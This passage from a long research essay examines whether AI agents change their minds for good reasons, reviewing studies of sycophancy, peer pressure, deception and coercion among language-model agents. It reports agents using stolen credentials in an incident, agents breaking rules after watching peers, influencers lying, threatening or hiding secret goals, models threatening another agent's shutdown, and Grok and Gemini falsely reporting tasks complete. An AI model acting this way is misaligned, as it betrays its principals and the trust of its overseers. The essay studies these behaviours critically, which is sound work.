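Wijk and colleagues found one agent that noticed another had apparently uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face, recognised this as an attack and declined to take part. OpenAI quotes others that called the activity unethical and left. Another agent kept using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because it thought the ethical risks were too great.

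In another case, one agent persuaded a second to behave better. The second agent was considering emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the board for consent or a veto. The first agent, which was probably itself involved in the attack, objected that the email would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get into a system. The second agent dropped the plan.

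A counterpart with no authority changed another agent's behaviour, and all five views can approve of this. The counterpart gave a relevant reason, and OpenAI would surely have preferred that no email went out. It is less clear that the reason persuaded the agent. The agent had asked for a veto and noted that it had received a clear one, so it may have obeyed out of the same deference that led another agent to accept "GO" as permission. An agent that defers to its peers in this way will behave well only when they make good decisions.

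None of the agents took the question to OpenAI. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. One thought that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, others saw no way to reach anyone, and some raised their concerns on the board instead. On the endorsement view, this is the main failure, because an agent that can't reach its principal still has no right to accept a substitute, and any of these agents could have stopped.

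### Whether any objective changed

OpenAI thinks that some objectives changed. It lists agents adopting one another's goals as one of four patterns of misalignment that contributed to the incident. The best direct evidence is an agent's remark: "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." This could mean that the agent now cared about the group's success for its own sake. It could also mean that the agent was still trying to pass its original task. If that task was impossible, helping the group find a general way to cheat may have been its best remaining chance of passing.

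Cases in which agents expected nothing in return are harder to explain as detours. Some agents set up experiments that would send information to the board only after their own run had ended, and one described this as altruistic. They evidently gave some weight to the other agents' success, but we don't know whether they did so before finding the board.

A researcher could test whether the messages changed only the agents' beliefs by giving fresh copies of the model the same facts, and the belief that they were poisoned, without any messages from the board. If the copies volunteered as often as the agents on the board did, the messages had probably changed only what the agents believed. If the copies volunteered much less often, the recruiters had done more than inform the agents, although the difference could come from either pressure or a new goal. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this comparison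 because they had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

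## Do language models change their minds for good reasons?

The permissive view and the view based on how influence works both require a listener that can tell good reasons from bad ones. If a language model would change its mind just as readily after reading nonsense, the change would be hard to call legitimate on either view, even if the argument it received was good.

### What a fair test requires

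A model that always gives in and a model that weighs arguments well will both change their answers after a good argument, so we can't learn much from how often a model changes its answer. A fair test keeps the conclusion fixed and varies the support for it. A researcher could send each of the following messages to a fresh copy of the buyer's agent. All except the last conclude that the agent should order B. For the correct responses, we assume, as before, that the agent's belief in a 10% failure rate for A should get as much weight as a record of 20 laptops.

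| Message | Correct estimate of A's failure rate | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable test in which 25 of 100 A's failed | 22.5% | B |
| A checkable test in which 5 of 20 A's failed | 17.5% | A |
| An irrelevant argument, such as that A's maker has a new logo | 10% | A |
| A bare assertion that B is the better buy | 10% | A |
| The same assertion with several hundred words of filler | 10% | A |
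| A neutral request to check the choice again | 10% | A |

The neutral request shows how often the agent changes its order just because it reconsiders, and the bare assertion shows how much more often it does so when someone disagrees. An agent that rejects every correction isn't reasoning well either, so the researcher also needs cases in which the agent starts out wrong.

The source should vary too. Who sent the data should make little difference if the agent can check them. Otherwise, figures from an independent laboratory should count for much more than the same figures from the seller.

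Asking for the estimate as well as the order matters because an agent's answer, belief and objective can change separately. After the small test, the agent should change its belief but not its order. An agent that says "B" to end an argument may have changed neither its belief nor its objective. An agent that has begun to care about the seller's profits has changed its objective, even if it still thinks A fails 10% of the time.

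### When two models disagree

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one language model changes its answer after seeing another's. The researchers tested seven open-weight models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI on three tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, judging whether it was sarcastic, and answering yes-or-no common-sense questions. Two models first answered separately and explained their answers. When they disagreed, the researchers showed one of them the other's answer and explanation alongside its own and asked it to reconsider. They ran each step ten times and scored the influence from 0, if the reconsidering model's answers stayed the same, to 1, if it always switched.

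Most scores were above 0.5. They depended more on the listener than on the speaker, with average scores having a standard deviation of 0.19 across listeners and 0.10 across speakers. A model's consistency when answering alone was also a poor guide to how well it would resist persuasion. Google's Gemma 27B gave the same answer all ten times on 99.95% of the sarcasm items, yet scored 0.89 as a listener on that task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was much less consistent but scored only 0.28.

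The speaker's limited influence is only weak evidence that the models were ignoring the explanations. Some speakers presumably argue better than others, so we might expect the speaker to matter more if the models mainly weighed arguments. But the explanations may have been about equally good.

In two follow-up tests on the sarcasm task, the researchers removed the explanations and left only the answers. The influence of Alibaba's Qwen 72B on Meta's Llama 70B fell only from 0.53 to 0.45, so most of that influence came from Qwen's answer alone. Llama's influence on Qwen rose from 0.13 to 0.53. Llama's explanations may have made it less persuasive, or Qwen may have given way because the researchers had also removed its own explanation, leaving it without the reasoning behind its original answer.

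The second test swapped the names, so each model saw its own answer and explanation under its peer's name and its peer's under its own. Both Llama 70B and gpt-oss-20b gave more weight to what gpt-oss-20b had written, whichever name was on it. So the content did matter, although the more persuasive explanation was not necessarily the sounder one.

### Reasoning or padding

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, came closer to separating good arguments from bad ones. They tested seven models, some with a reasoning mode that writes out a chain of thought before answering. On factual questions, the speaker argued for a particular wrong option after the listener had already chosen the right one.

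Speakers' success rate rose by an average of 21 percentage points when they included their chain of thought in the message. Listeners were harder to mislead when they used their own reasoning mode, which lowered the speakers' success rate by 3.4 points when speakers kept their thinking private and by 10.4 points when they shared it.

To find out why the speaker's chain of thought was so persuasive, Zhao and colleagues then replaced it with other text. They used one speaker, Tencent's Hunyuan 7B, and one listener, Qwen2.5 7B.

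| What the speaker added to its argument | Listener adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Its own chain of thought | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| Its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's chain of thought on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding was almost as persuasive as reasoning, and repetition was more persuasive than reasoning. The success rate rose from 47.0% with 20 tokens of padding to 67.8% with 1,000. The last row is the main evidence that the listener responded to content at all. Zhao and colleagues think that poor or conflicting reasoning made the listener harder to persuade.

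This result counts against calling these changes of mind rational, but the listener was a small model with no reasoning mode, and it had to reply with a single letter, so it couldn't work through the argument before answering. Every argument was also for a wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sound argument would have been more persuasive than the padding. Zhao and colleagues say they measured changes of answer, not lasting changes of belief.

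Other experiments suggest that the quality of an argument has some influence. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) used a separate model to grade both sides of 319 disagreements on a 25-point scale. When a model gave up its answer, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher on average than the original argument. When it kept its answer, the original argument scored 2.58 points higher. But models gave in to casual, assertive disagreement 84.5% of the time, and they gave up right answers as well as wrong ones.

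An argument can also have more effect when other agents agree with it. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) gave models counterarguments of four strengths, either alone or along with the information that two other agents agreed. Of the 22 models, 21 tended to be more likely to change their answers when told of the agreement. This could be reasonable if the other agents had thought about the question independently, which copies of one model may not do.

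### Telling good corrections from bad ones

Li and colleagues also ran 6,925 debates in which three copies of a model answered a multiple-choice question separately and then discussed it for three rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B revised their answers about equally often, but discussion turned a correct majority into a wrong one in 2.15% of cases for Sonnet and 8.46% for Llama, a difference that counting changed answers would miss.

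Discussion turned 253 correct majorities wrong across all the debates, 251 of them in the 6,525 debates that the researchers ran on their own machines. In those 6,525 debates, it also corrected 804 wrong majorities. But *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), which counted individual agents instead of majorities, found more switches from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Whether models learn from each other on balance seems to depend on the models, the questions and how researchers count the changes.

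Some of the improvement might also have come from agents simply reconsidering their answers. In a follow-up, Li and colleagues had each agent revise its answer in private. Across 12 settings, the private groups were 1.4 to 4.8 percentage points less accurate than the debating groups when tied votes counted as wrong. Giving partial credit for ties removed most of this gap, so the peers' arguments may have added little beyond what agents gained by reconsidering alone.

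Even that benefit depends on honest participants. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) added one agent that argued confidently and coherently for wrong answers. It lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds of debate didn't reliably help, and letting the agents look up documents could make things worse by making flawed arguments seem more credible. These changes in answers don't prove that the listeners reasoned badly, because a skilled liar can mislead a careful listener too.

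To separate good judgement from mere stubbornness, we need to compare how a model responds when the speaker is right and when the speaker is wrong. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, did this with seven models. They selected questions that each model consistently got right or consistently got wrong, and a simulated user then pushed for a different answer in the same words in both cases. Their measure of discrimination comes from signal detection theory:

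d′ = z(share of valid corrections accepted) − z(share of wrong challenges accepted)

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A model that accepts 84% of valid corrections and 50% of wrong challenges has a d′ of about 1, and so does a model that accepts 50% of valid corrections and 16% of wrong challenges. The second model is more reluctant to change its mind, but no better at telling when it should. A model that accepts valid corrections and wrong challenges equally often has a d′ of 0.

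Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 did best, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, and gave in to users who were wrong at most 25% of the time. Three of Mistral's Ministral models and DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B abandoned 96–100% of its correct answers under pressure, but changed only 4% of them when the user just asked it to double-check. All five weaker models accepted at least 79% of valid corrections, so they would have scored well on a test that used only valid corrections.

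Stronger wording made little difference for most models, and made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in. Naming a textbook that the model couldn't consult was more effective, making five of the seven models readier to concede and four of them worse at telling right corrections from wrong ones. Three models were also told to change an answer only if a second check or verifiable evidence supported the change. This instruction cut Llama's concessions to wrong users who claimed authority from 97% to 11%, but it also cut its acceptance of valid corrections from 99% to 38%.

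The users in this experiment gave no arguments, so a high d′ shows that a model can recheck its own answer well, not that it can judge someone else's reasoning. Models may also have more reason to defer to a user than to another company's agent.

### Stated beliefs and Bayes' rule

Researchers can ask a model for probabilities and compare its answers with those Bayes' rule requires. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model all the probabilities it needed and asked it, after each experimental result, how likely each protein was. The models' answers were far from correct without a reasoning mode, but the newer models were almost exactly right when they used one.

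In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but couldn't run one, and it sometimes made up the results. With a tool for running code, it wrote a proper simulation and came close to the correct answer. So models can update very well when they have time to reason, suitable tools and clearly described evidence. But nobody was trying to persuade the models in these tests, and a seller seldom states how likely it was to send each message if A were reliable.

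Filbry and colleagues also found that a model's probabilities often contradicted one another across separate conversations, while the stronger models were mostly consistent within one conversation. Anyone who wants to know what a buyer's agent believes about A should therefore ask within the negotiation, or in a copy of it, rather than in a new chat.

Earlier studies give mixed results on how well language models follow Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models followed the rule more closely. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates drifted further from it as a game went on, which could matter in a negotiation of fifty messages. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models weighing evidence in prosecution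 and defence scenarios roughly followed the rule, but their errors persisted even when the prompt told them to apply it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that several models, including GPT-4o, gave opposing advice from another model more weight than an ideal Bayesian would.

An opinion can be evidence, so a model that moves towards someone's view isn't necessarily deferring to them. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate deference from a response to evidence by varying whose opinion the prompt mentioned. They gave models a relevant piece of evidence and asked them to estimate, for example, how a conversation would end or whether an action was moral. The prompt mentioned nobody's opinion in one condition, a named third party's expectation in another, and the user's in the last. If models move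 further when the expectation is the user's than when it is the third party's, the difference is probably deference, unless something else explains it better.

Nearly all the models shifted their estimates more in response to the user than to the third party, but the size of the difference varied widely. The extra shift would take a 50% estimate to about 65% for Llama 3.2 3B, and only to about 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o-mini shifted mostly in response to the third party, whose opinion alone would take a 50% estimate to 58%. This third-party effect is more relevant to a seller's agent, which is also a third party and whose unsupported opinion should count for almost nothing.

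The models' estimates also typically differed by 20 to 45 percentage points from what Bayes' rule implied given their own stated assumptions, even when the prompt contained nobody's opinion. Some models adjusted their estimates too little in response to the evidence, and deferring to the user then happened to bring them closer to the correct figure. A buyer's agent could likewise arrive at the right failure rate because it gave in to the seller.

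Models may also fail to use abilities they have. The six models in *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reliably spotted fabricated statistics when they examined a source by itself, but treated the same statistics as valid when combining several sources. Sometimes they noticed the problem in their written reasoning and endorsed the source anyway. A buyer's agent that passes a test on single reports could therefore still be misled when it combines ten.

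### What agents do under peer pressure

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, a model's willingness to give up correct answers didn't predict whether it would break a rule. In a second experiment, the seven models acted as customer-support agents and were allowed to change an account's email address only after the system had verified the user. Five never made an unverified change in 960 conversations each, including Llama, which had given up nearly every correct answer. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of these the user had claimed authority. A clear rule about verification may be easier to hold on to than a belief about chemistry, and an instruction to buy the cheapest laptop probably falls in between.

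An agent in the July incident wrote "peers doing it", which prompted a test of how peers affect what an agent does. In *Peer pressure works on AI agents* (2026), Laurmaa, of the security company Check Point, describes an agent in a simulated finance team. The agent needed a file from a folder it had been instructed not to open. It could open the folder or report that it was stuck. Before each step, it read a board where ten teammates posted messages that the researchers had scripted.

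| What the teammates did | Agent opened the folder |
|---|---|
| Nothing to encourage it (first series) | 33% |
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the costs | 9% |
| Asked it to return a favour | 17% |
| Nobody changed course (second series) | 44% |
| Eight promised to obey the rule, then reported opening the folder | 98% |

The agent was less likely to commit a violation when it was given arguments for doing so, perhaps because they drew its attention to the rule. Watching teammates change course made a violation almost certain, even though they gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to join them. As in the July incident, the teammates' behavior was poor evidence of what the agent was allowed to do. In more than 400 violations, the agent never cited a teammate as a reason.

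We can't tell from these changes in action whether the agent came to believe that the rule no longer mattered or cared less about following it. The figures would probably differ in other settings, because Laurmaa used only one model and adjusted the scenario to make the agent start out undecided.

### Whether models came to care about something new

*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring a change in what an agent values. The targets were copies of Llama 3.1 8B playing 3,309 characters based on respondents to an American social survey. Another copy, the persuader, spent 30 turns trying to make the target's belief about some topic more extreme. The belief was either one the character already considered important, such as the value of time outdoors, or a trivial one, such as whether mountains are more inspiring than beaches.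 In matched control conversations, the persuader discussed the same belief neutrally.

Every five turns, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would support violent protest or go to war for the belief. All six measures rose above those in the control conversations, even for trivial beliefs, and rose more for beliefs the character already held dear. Closely related beliefs also became more extreme, while an unrelated one changed much less, which suggests that the target wasn't just giving higher numbers to every question.

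The results show changes in reported attitudes and promises, but no target spent any money. Each target was playing a person, so it may have been predicting how someone like that would react to 30 turns of encouragement, without any change in its own goals. The influencer could also use flattery or unverified claims, and the experiment didn't compare sound arguments with unsound ones.

A better test would use a purchasing agent that isn't playing a human character and follow it from the negotiation over laptops to its next purchase. The test would check whether the agent paid extra for repairable monitors even after its principal had said that repairability didn't matter.

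### Consequences for the first two views

The permissive view can apply to some current models, but only under suitable conditions. An agent with a reasoning mode, a calculation tool and the full data from a test of 100 laptops may well update as Bayes' rule requires, in which case its switch to B is legitimate. The same model might switch for a worse reason if it had to answer at once. A principal who relies on this view therefore has to make sure their agent can reason and check before it orders.

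The view also implies that an agent can order the right laptop without having been legitimately persuaded. If it would also have ordered B after reading a page of padding, a sound test may have had little effect on its choice.

On the view based on how influence works, a seller that discovers this weakness and starts sending padding is at fault. It is using meaningless tokens to win orders, which doesn't engage the agent's reasoning. The same goes for a seller that makes up a textbook citation.

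Messages that combine evidence with filler are harder to judge. Suppose the seller sends the sound test together with 1,000 tokens of filler, and the agent orders B. A researcher can send the test and the filler separately to fresh copies of the agent. If only the test leads to an order for B, the evidence persuaded the agent and the filler was harmless. If only the filler does, the influence was illegitimate, even though B was the better buy. If each does on its own, the agent had a good reason to switch but would have switched without it. The seller may then deserve blame for trying to exploit the agent, but the principal has little reason to undo the order, because the evidence supports buying B.

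## Can persuasion be separated from deception and pressure in practice?

A seller that can pad a sound test with filler can also add a lie or a threat. If the buyer's agent then orders B, someone has to work out which part of the message changed its choice. Smith and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by giving each influencing agent only one method, so they could measure persuasion, deception and coercion separately, but the agents mixed the methods anyway.

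### Three methods and five settings

Smith and colleagues define persuasion, deception and coercion by how each affects the target's decision. In persuasion, an agent offers information, arguments or ways of framing a question, and the target comes to prefer what the agent asked for. In deception, the agent gives the target false premises to reason from. In coercion, it threatens or imposes penalties, and the target complies to avoid them. The researchers left the target's awareness of the influence and its autonomy out of the definitions because it is unclear what either would mean for an AI agent.

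Persuasion in this study covers much more than rational persuasion. It includes flattery, peer pressure and appeals to bias, which many philosophers would call manipulation. A high rate of persuasion therefore doesn't mean that the targets heard good arguments.

| Setting | What the influencer wants | The target's job |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy review | Approval of a product feature that breaks data protection rules | Apply the privacy policy |
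| Code review | Approval of code with a hidden flaw | Apply the review policy |
| Methodology review | Approval of a research report that departs from its registered plan without saying so | Check the report against the plan |
| Scheduling | The meeting time its own user prefers | Find a good time for its own user |
| Shared research | A change in its colleague's line of research | Pursue the approach it was given |

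In the first four settings, six models played the influencer and three played the target, producing over 52,000 usable conversations. Each agent could send up to four messages per review. In the baseline runs, the influencer presented its request neutrally and accepted the reviewer's first decision. In the other runs, it was told to win approval by one of the three methods, and for persuasion and coercion it was also told not to make anything up.

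### Being told to influence and attempting it

Smith and colleagues report the effect of telling an agent to use a method, whether or not it obeys. They also report the effect for only those runs in which the agent attempted the method and followed the other rules.

| Reviews | Requests approved | Effect of being told to (percentage points) | Effect when attempted (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
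| Baseline | 8% | | |
| Persuasion | 27% | +19 | +18 |
| Deception | 40% | +31 | +36 |
| Coercion | 14% | +6 | +15 |

The two figures for coercion differ so much partly because some models refused to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its coercion runs. A company that wants to know what would happen if someone instructed its agents to use coercion needs the lower figure. The higher figure is closer to the effect of a threat once an agent makes it, but it isn't a fair experimental comparison because the researchers selected the runs behind it after seeing how the agent behaved.

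They therefore made a third estimate by dividing the effect of the instruction by the share of runs in which the instruction produced an attempt. For coercion, this is 5.9 / 0.62, or about 9.5 points. The method assumes that the instruction affects the reviewer only through attempts, which isn't quite true, since approvals also rose in runs without a threat. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to about 6 points. For persuasion, all the methods give between 18 and 20 points.

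All these figures are also hard to interpret because a baseline run ended at the reviewer's first decision, while an influencer with a method to use could continue after a rejection. At the reviewer's first reply, persuasion had raised approvals by only 1.5 points, and the rest of the effect built up over later turns. Some reviewers might have changed their decisions after a neutral request to look again, but the study didn't test this, so we can't tell how much of the 19 points came from what the influencer said and how much from the reviewer having more chances to approve.

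### Negotiating a meeting

In the scheduling setting, two assistants had to agree on one of eight times. Each user's favourite time clashed with something in the other user's diary, and exactly one time suited both. When the assistants negotiated honestly, they nearly always found that time.

| Condition | Influencer's preferred time | Another acceptable time | No meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3% | 97% | 0% |
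| Persuasion | 36% | 29% | 35% |
| Deception | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| Coercion | 54% | 2% | 45% |

The influencer got its preferred time far more often with persuasion than with honest negotiation, but failed negotiations cancelled out the gain. Smith and colleagues gave it 1 point for its preferred time, half a point for another acceptable time, and nothing for a costly time or no meeting. It averaged 0.51 points both at baseline and with persuasion. The coercion figures aren't comparable with the others because those runs were shorter and the influencer wasn't allowed to concede.

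The result depended heavily on the target. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the influencer's preferred time in only 1% of persuasion runs. It offered a compromise in 94%, but the influencer usually turned it down, and 62% of the runs ended without a meeting. GPT-5.4 mini gave in 62% of the time.

It is hard to say how much of this was persuasion. The influencer's instructions told it to hold out for its preferred time unless something important changed, and in every run that failed, it held out to the end. Refusing to move puts pressure on an assistant whose user would rather have an inconvenient meeting than none. It isn't an argument or a lie, and it isn't normally a threat, since both sides are free to refuse a deal. An assistant that gives in to this pressure may still think the compromise was better.

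If legitimacy depends on how the influence works, stubbornness is hard to object to, because it is normal in a negotiation. The target's user might still object that their assistant gave up an hour they had booked for something else when another time would have suited everyone. The assistant was doing its job if it gave in because not meeting would have been worse for its user. But if it gave in because the other user's meeting seemed important, it had started working for the other user, much as the buyer's agent would start working for the seller if it agreed to seek the best deal for both sides.

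### Redirecting a colleague

In the shared research setting, the agents worked for the same principal and studied how to train a strong model with a weaker model's answers. Each had its own approach to pursue, and they shared a forum and a workspace. In some runs, one agent also had secret instructions to get the other to switch to a different approach. It could do this only through its research posts and results. A grading model then judged whether the other agent had moved at least halfway to the new approach.

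The secret instructions raised the rate of such changes of direction by 21 percentage points. The effect was 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to redirect another copy of itself, but several other influencers had little or no effect.

Of the five settings, this one comes closest to testing persuasion alone. The influencer couldn't threaten anyone, and it was instructed not to fabricate anything and rarely did. The new approaches were also real research ideas. Good researchers sometimes drop an approach because of a colleague's results, so many of these changes could be legitimate under the permissive view if the targets weighed the results properly.

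Yet the influencer was hiding its purpose. Its colleague had reason to think the posts came from an agent trying to help the research succeed, and would probably have read them differently if it had known about the secret instructions. The study doesn't count a hidden purpose as a false claim, but by Walton's standards, the influencer was breaking the rules of a joint inquiry even if every post was accurate.

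The view that persuasion must not change an agent's ends is hard to apply here because the target's approach could be a means or part of its task. If the principal only wanted a good training method, the target changed its means. But if the principal wanted the agents to cover more ground by each exploring a different approach, the target stopped doing its task.

### Lies with the arguments, arguments with the threats

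In the reviews, 57% of the persuasion conversations contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% at baseline. The conversations with a false claim produced 62% of the approvals won under the persuasion instructions. In about a third of these conversations, the influencer admitted afterwards that it had said something it believed was false. In the rest, it may have made a mistake or may have lied without admitting it.

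But persuasion didn't depend entirely on these falsehoods. The figures imply that reviewers approved about 30% of requests in conversations with a false claim and 24% in those without one. GPT-5.4 made false claims in only 13% of its persuasion conversations and won approval in 31%, while Grok 4.20 made them in 81% and won approval in 15%. So models can persuade without lying much, but telling them not to lie doesn't ensure that they won't.

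The true amount of deception is probably higher, because the study counts a claim as false only if the documents in the scenario contradict it. It doesn't count omissions, slanted wording or claims nobody could check. For example, if a seller's agent tells a buyer that its factory tests every laptop, that counts as deception only if the buyer has a document that contradicts it. Smith and colleagues read 30 approvals from the code reviews in which the influencer had permission to deceive but made no false claim by this standard. In 24 of them, the reviewer relied partly on statements about how the company used the software, which no document covered.

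Threats were also hard to isolate. False claims appeared in 42% of the coercion conversations, and nearly all the approvals that followed a threat came either at the reviewer's first reply or after the influencer had also argued its case. Making more threats didn't clearly help. In the reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in almost none of its coercion runs and Kimi K2.6 made them in 98%, but both won approval in 18%.

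When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time and said it had no bearing on their decision 77% of the time. Reviewers that approved a request after a threat never gave the threat as their reason. They may have found the arguments convincing, or they may have given in to the threat and used the arguments to avoid admitting it. Reviewers were much worse at disregarding falsehoods, and Smith and colleagues conclude that an agent's resistance to open pressure is weak evidence that it can resist deception.

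That resistance may also be weaker in other jobs. A threat to a reviewer's own record has nothing to do with whether the code is safe, so the reviewer can ignore it and still do its job well. A buyer's agent can't ignore every threat, because some, such as a threat to cancel the office's support contract, would harm its principal if carried out.

The reviewers' approvals are also hard to classify as changes in either beliefs or ends. In about 60% of the approvals under persuasion or deception, the reviewer had changed its view of how serious a problem was, compared with 1% at baseline. This looks like a change of belief, and the reviewer could still think it was applying the policy. But if a reviewer will call any flaw minor after enough argument, it is no longer doing what its principal wanted, even if it believes its aim is the same.

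Even people who read the conversations often disagreed about what had happened in them. Smith and colleagues had two people read each of 53 conversations. The two readers agreed 58% of the time on whether the influencer had attempted persuasion, and 77% of the time on whether it had made a threat. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.17 for persuasion and 0.39 for threats. The readers weren't experts, but a rule against "undue persuasion" would be hard to enforce if people agreed this rarely on whether persuasion had been attempted.

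Smith and colleagues think that persuasion may be harder to guard against than deception or pressure. Developers can try to train models not to lie or threaten, but persuasion has many legitimate uses. This seems right, though their results suggest that deception won't be easy to remove either, because much of it consists of claims that no one in the conversation can check.

The study has some limits. Every request in the reviews deserved rejection, so we can't tell whether the reviewers would have responded better to good arguments than to bad ones. The reviewers also had reasoning turned off, and Zhao and colleagues found that listeners were harder to mislead when reasoning was on. The influencers in the coercion runs had more power over their reviewers than a sensible company would give them. The study covers only pairs of agents, and some of the models may have detected that they were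 being tested.

### Pressure that nobody asked for

The influencers in that study were following instructions. In 2026, Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML) tested whether AI models would pressure another agent without being told to. The model under test worked in a simulated office and needed a simple piece of work from an agent called Atlas, which always politely refused. The model could write to Atlas again or report the task as failed or complete. CaML ranked the model's messages to Atlas on a nine-step scale, from rewording the request to threatening Atlas's existence.

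When the model had no formal authority over Atlas, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro together made threats of this kind in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 together did so in 1 of 60. In versions that hid the scale from the models, calling the model a manager instead of a peer raised the number of conversations with such threats from 109 to 166 out of 240 for the first four models.

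Only Grok and Gemini lied about the result. When they had no way to report failure, each claimed in at least 20 of 30 conversations that the work was complete. When they could report failure, Grok never lied and Gemini lied once. Being able to report failure did not have a similar effect on the threats. So deception and pressure can have different causes, and a developer may be able to remove one without the other. The lies were also about the outcome of the task, so they deceived whoever relied on the report, while Atlas was only pressured.

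Atlas refused no matter what the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't show whether threats work. It can also be hard to say what counts as a threat. In the scenario, the company really would shut Atlas down for failing to do the work, so a manager who says this is giving Atlas true and relevant information, as a good manager might. The same sentence is a threat if the manager would arrange the shutdown, or mentions it only to frighten Atlas into obeying. DeepSeek might also behave differently in a real office. When it was the manager, its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 10 of 30 conversations, and it tended to make its most extreme threats in those.

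### True statements chosen for effect

An agent that never lies or threatens can still mislead. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave models three facts in favour of a decision and three against it, and asked for a short summary to help someone decide. They then repeated the request but added an ordinary institutional goal, such as increasing enrolment. They tested 12 model configurations on 160 scenarios.

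The goal changed the order and wording of the facts but hardly changed which facts the models included. Favourable facts came before unfavourable ones 4 to 17 percentage points more often, depending on the model, and all 12 configurations described the facts in terms that suited the goal better. For example, a cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". Giannouris and colleagues measured the summaries, not their effect on readers, but Laddha and colleagues' results on the position of instructions suggest that order could matter to an AI reader too.

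Few people would call a summary deceptive for putting its strongest arguments first, since advocates normally do this. But there is no obvious point at which favourable wording becomes misleading.

Models don't always clearly classify their own messages as either legitimate persuasion or deception. *Trilemma* (2026) examines agents that have to choose between honesty, keeping a confidence and getting a task done. In one example, Kimi K3 wanted to take a task that a colleague had privately said she would fail at, without revealing this to the team. In its reasoning, it called its explanation a "true framing" and, a little later, a "white lie". DeepSeek V4 Pro, in a similar position, reasoned: "I'm not fabricating facts; I'm selecting true facts." Both were protecting a confidence, which is a better motive than making a sale, but a seller's agent could use the same reasoning to withhold seven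 of its ten reports.

### One message at a time

A platform would find it convenient to check each message separately, approve the honest ones and block the rest. Suppose the seller sends the buyer's agent a true report that 5 of 20 units of product A failed, together with a false claim that A's maker charges £15 for delivery.

| What the agent believes | Cost of A | Cost of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
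| Neither claim | £640 | £680 | A |
| Only the true report | £670 | £680 | A |
| Only the false charge | £655 | £680 | A |
| Both claims | £685 | £680 | B |

The agent orders B only because it believes both claims. The true report accounts for most of the shift toward B, but it doesn't justify the order on its own, so the principal has good reason to cancel. If the seller had instead truthfully reported 25 failures in 100 laptops, A would have cost £690 even without the delivery charge, so the order would have been sound despite the same lie.

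We therefore need to judge the seller's conduct and the buyer's decision separately. The false claim is enough to condemn the seller in both cases. To judge the buyer's decision, we remove the lie and check whether what remains still supports that decision. The same method works for a threat that should not have affected the decision, such as one against a reviewer's record. A researcher can run this test on a fresh copy of the agent, as with filler.

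The method fails when there is no false part to remove. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of truthful posts about public events. A fact-checker looking at the posts one by one would have had no reason to block any of them, but together they suggested a claim that they didn't establish. In one case, posts about a siege at a café mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and a model concluded that there were 13 hostages. Twelve of the 14 models accepted such claims more than 65% of the time.

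Hu and colleagues also found that models could respond in much the same way to posts that did support a conclusion. How strongly a message affects an agent is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent had good reason to change its mind. Judging that requires comparing the conclusion with everything the agent had read, and even this may not be enough if the sender chose which reports to share. A platform can penalise a seller for one false sentence, but to decide whether the buyer's order should stand, it may need the whole conversation and the seven reports the seller never sent.

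## Can an observer tell the difference?

Even an observer with the whole conversation and all ten reports may not be able to tell why the buyer's agent ordered B. The observer could be the principal, a platform, an auditor or another model that monitors the agent. Any of them can look at what the agent did and the reasons it wrote down, if someone kept a record of them. Some can also change part of the conversation and rerun it, or examine the numbers inside the model.

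### What the order reveals

Suppose the observer sees only the order for B. The agent may now believe that A fails 25% of the time, so it expects A to cost £700 and B £680. Or it may still believe that A fails 10% of the time but now treat each B as though it came with a £50 bonus, so it counts A as costing £640 and B as costing £630.

The observer can tell these two explanations apart by offering the agent a choice between A and another model, C, which costs £660 and never fails. An agent that puts A's cost at £700 will prefer C, while one that puts it at £640 will prefer A.

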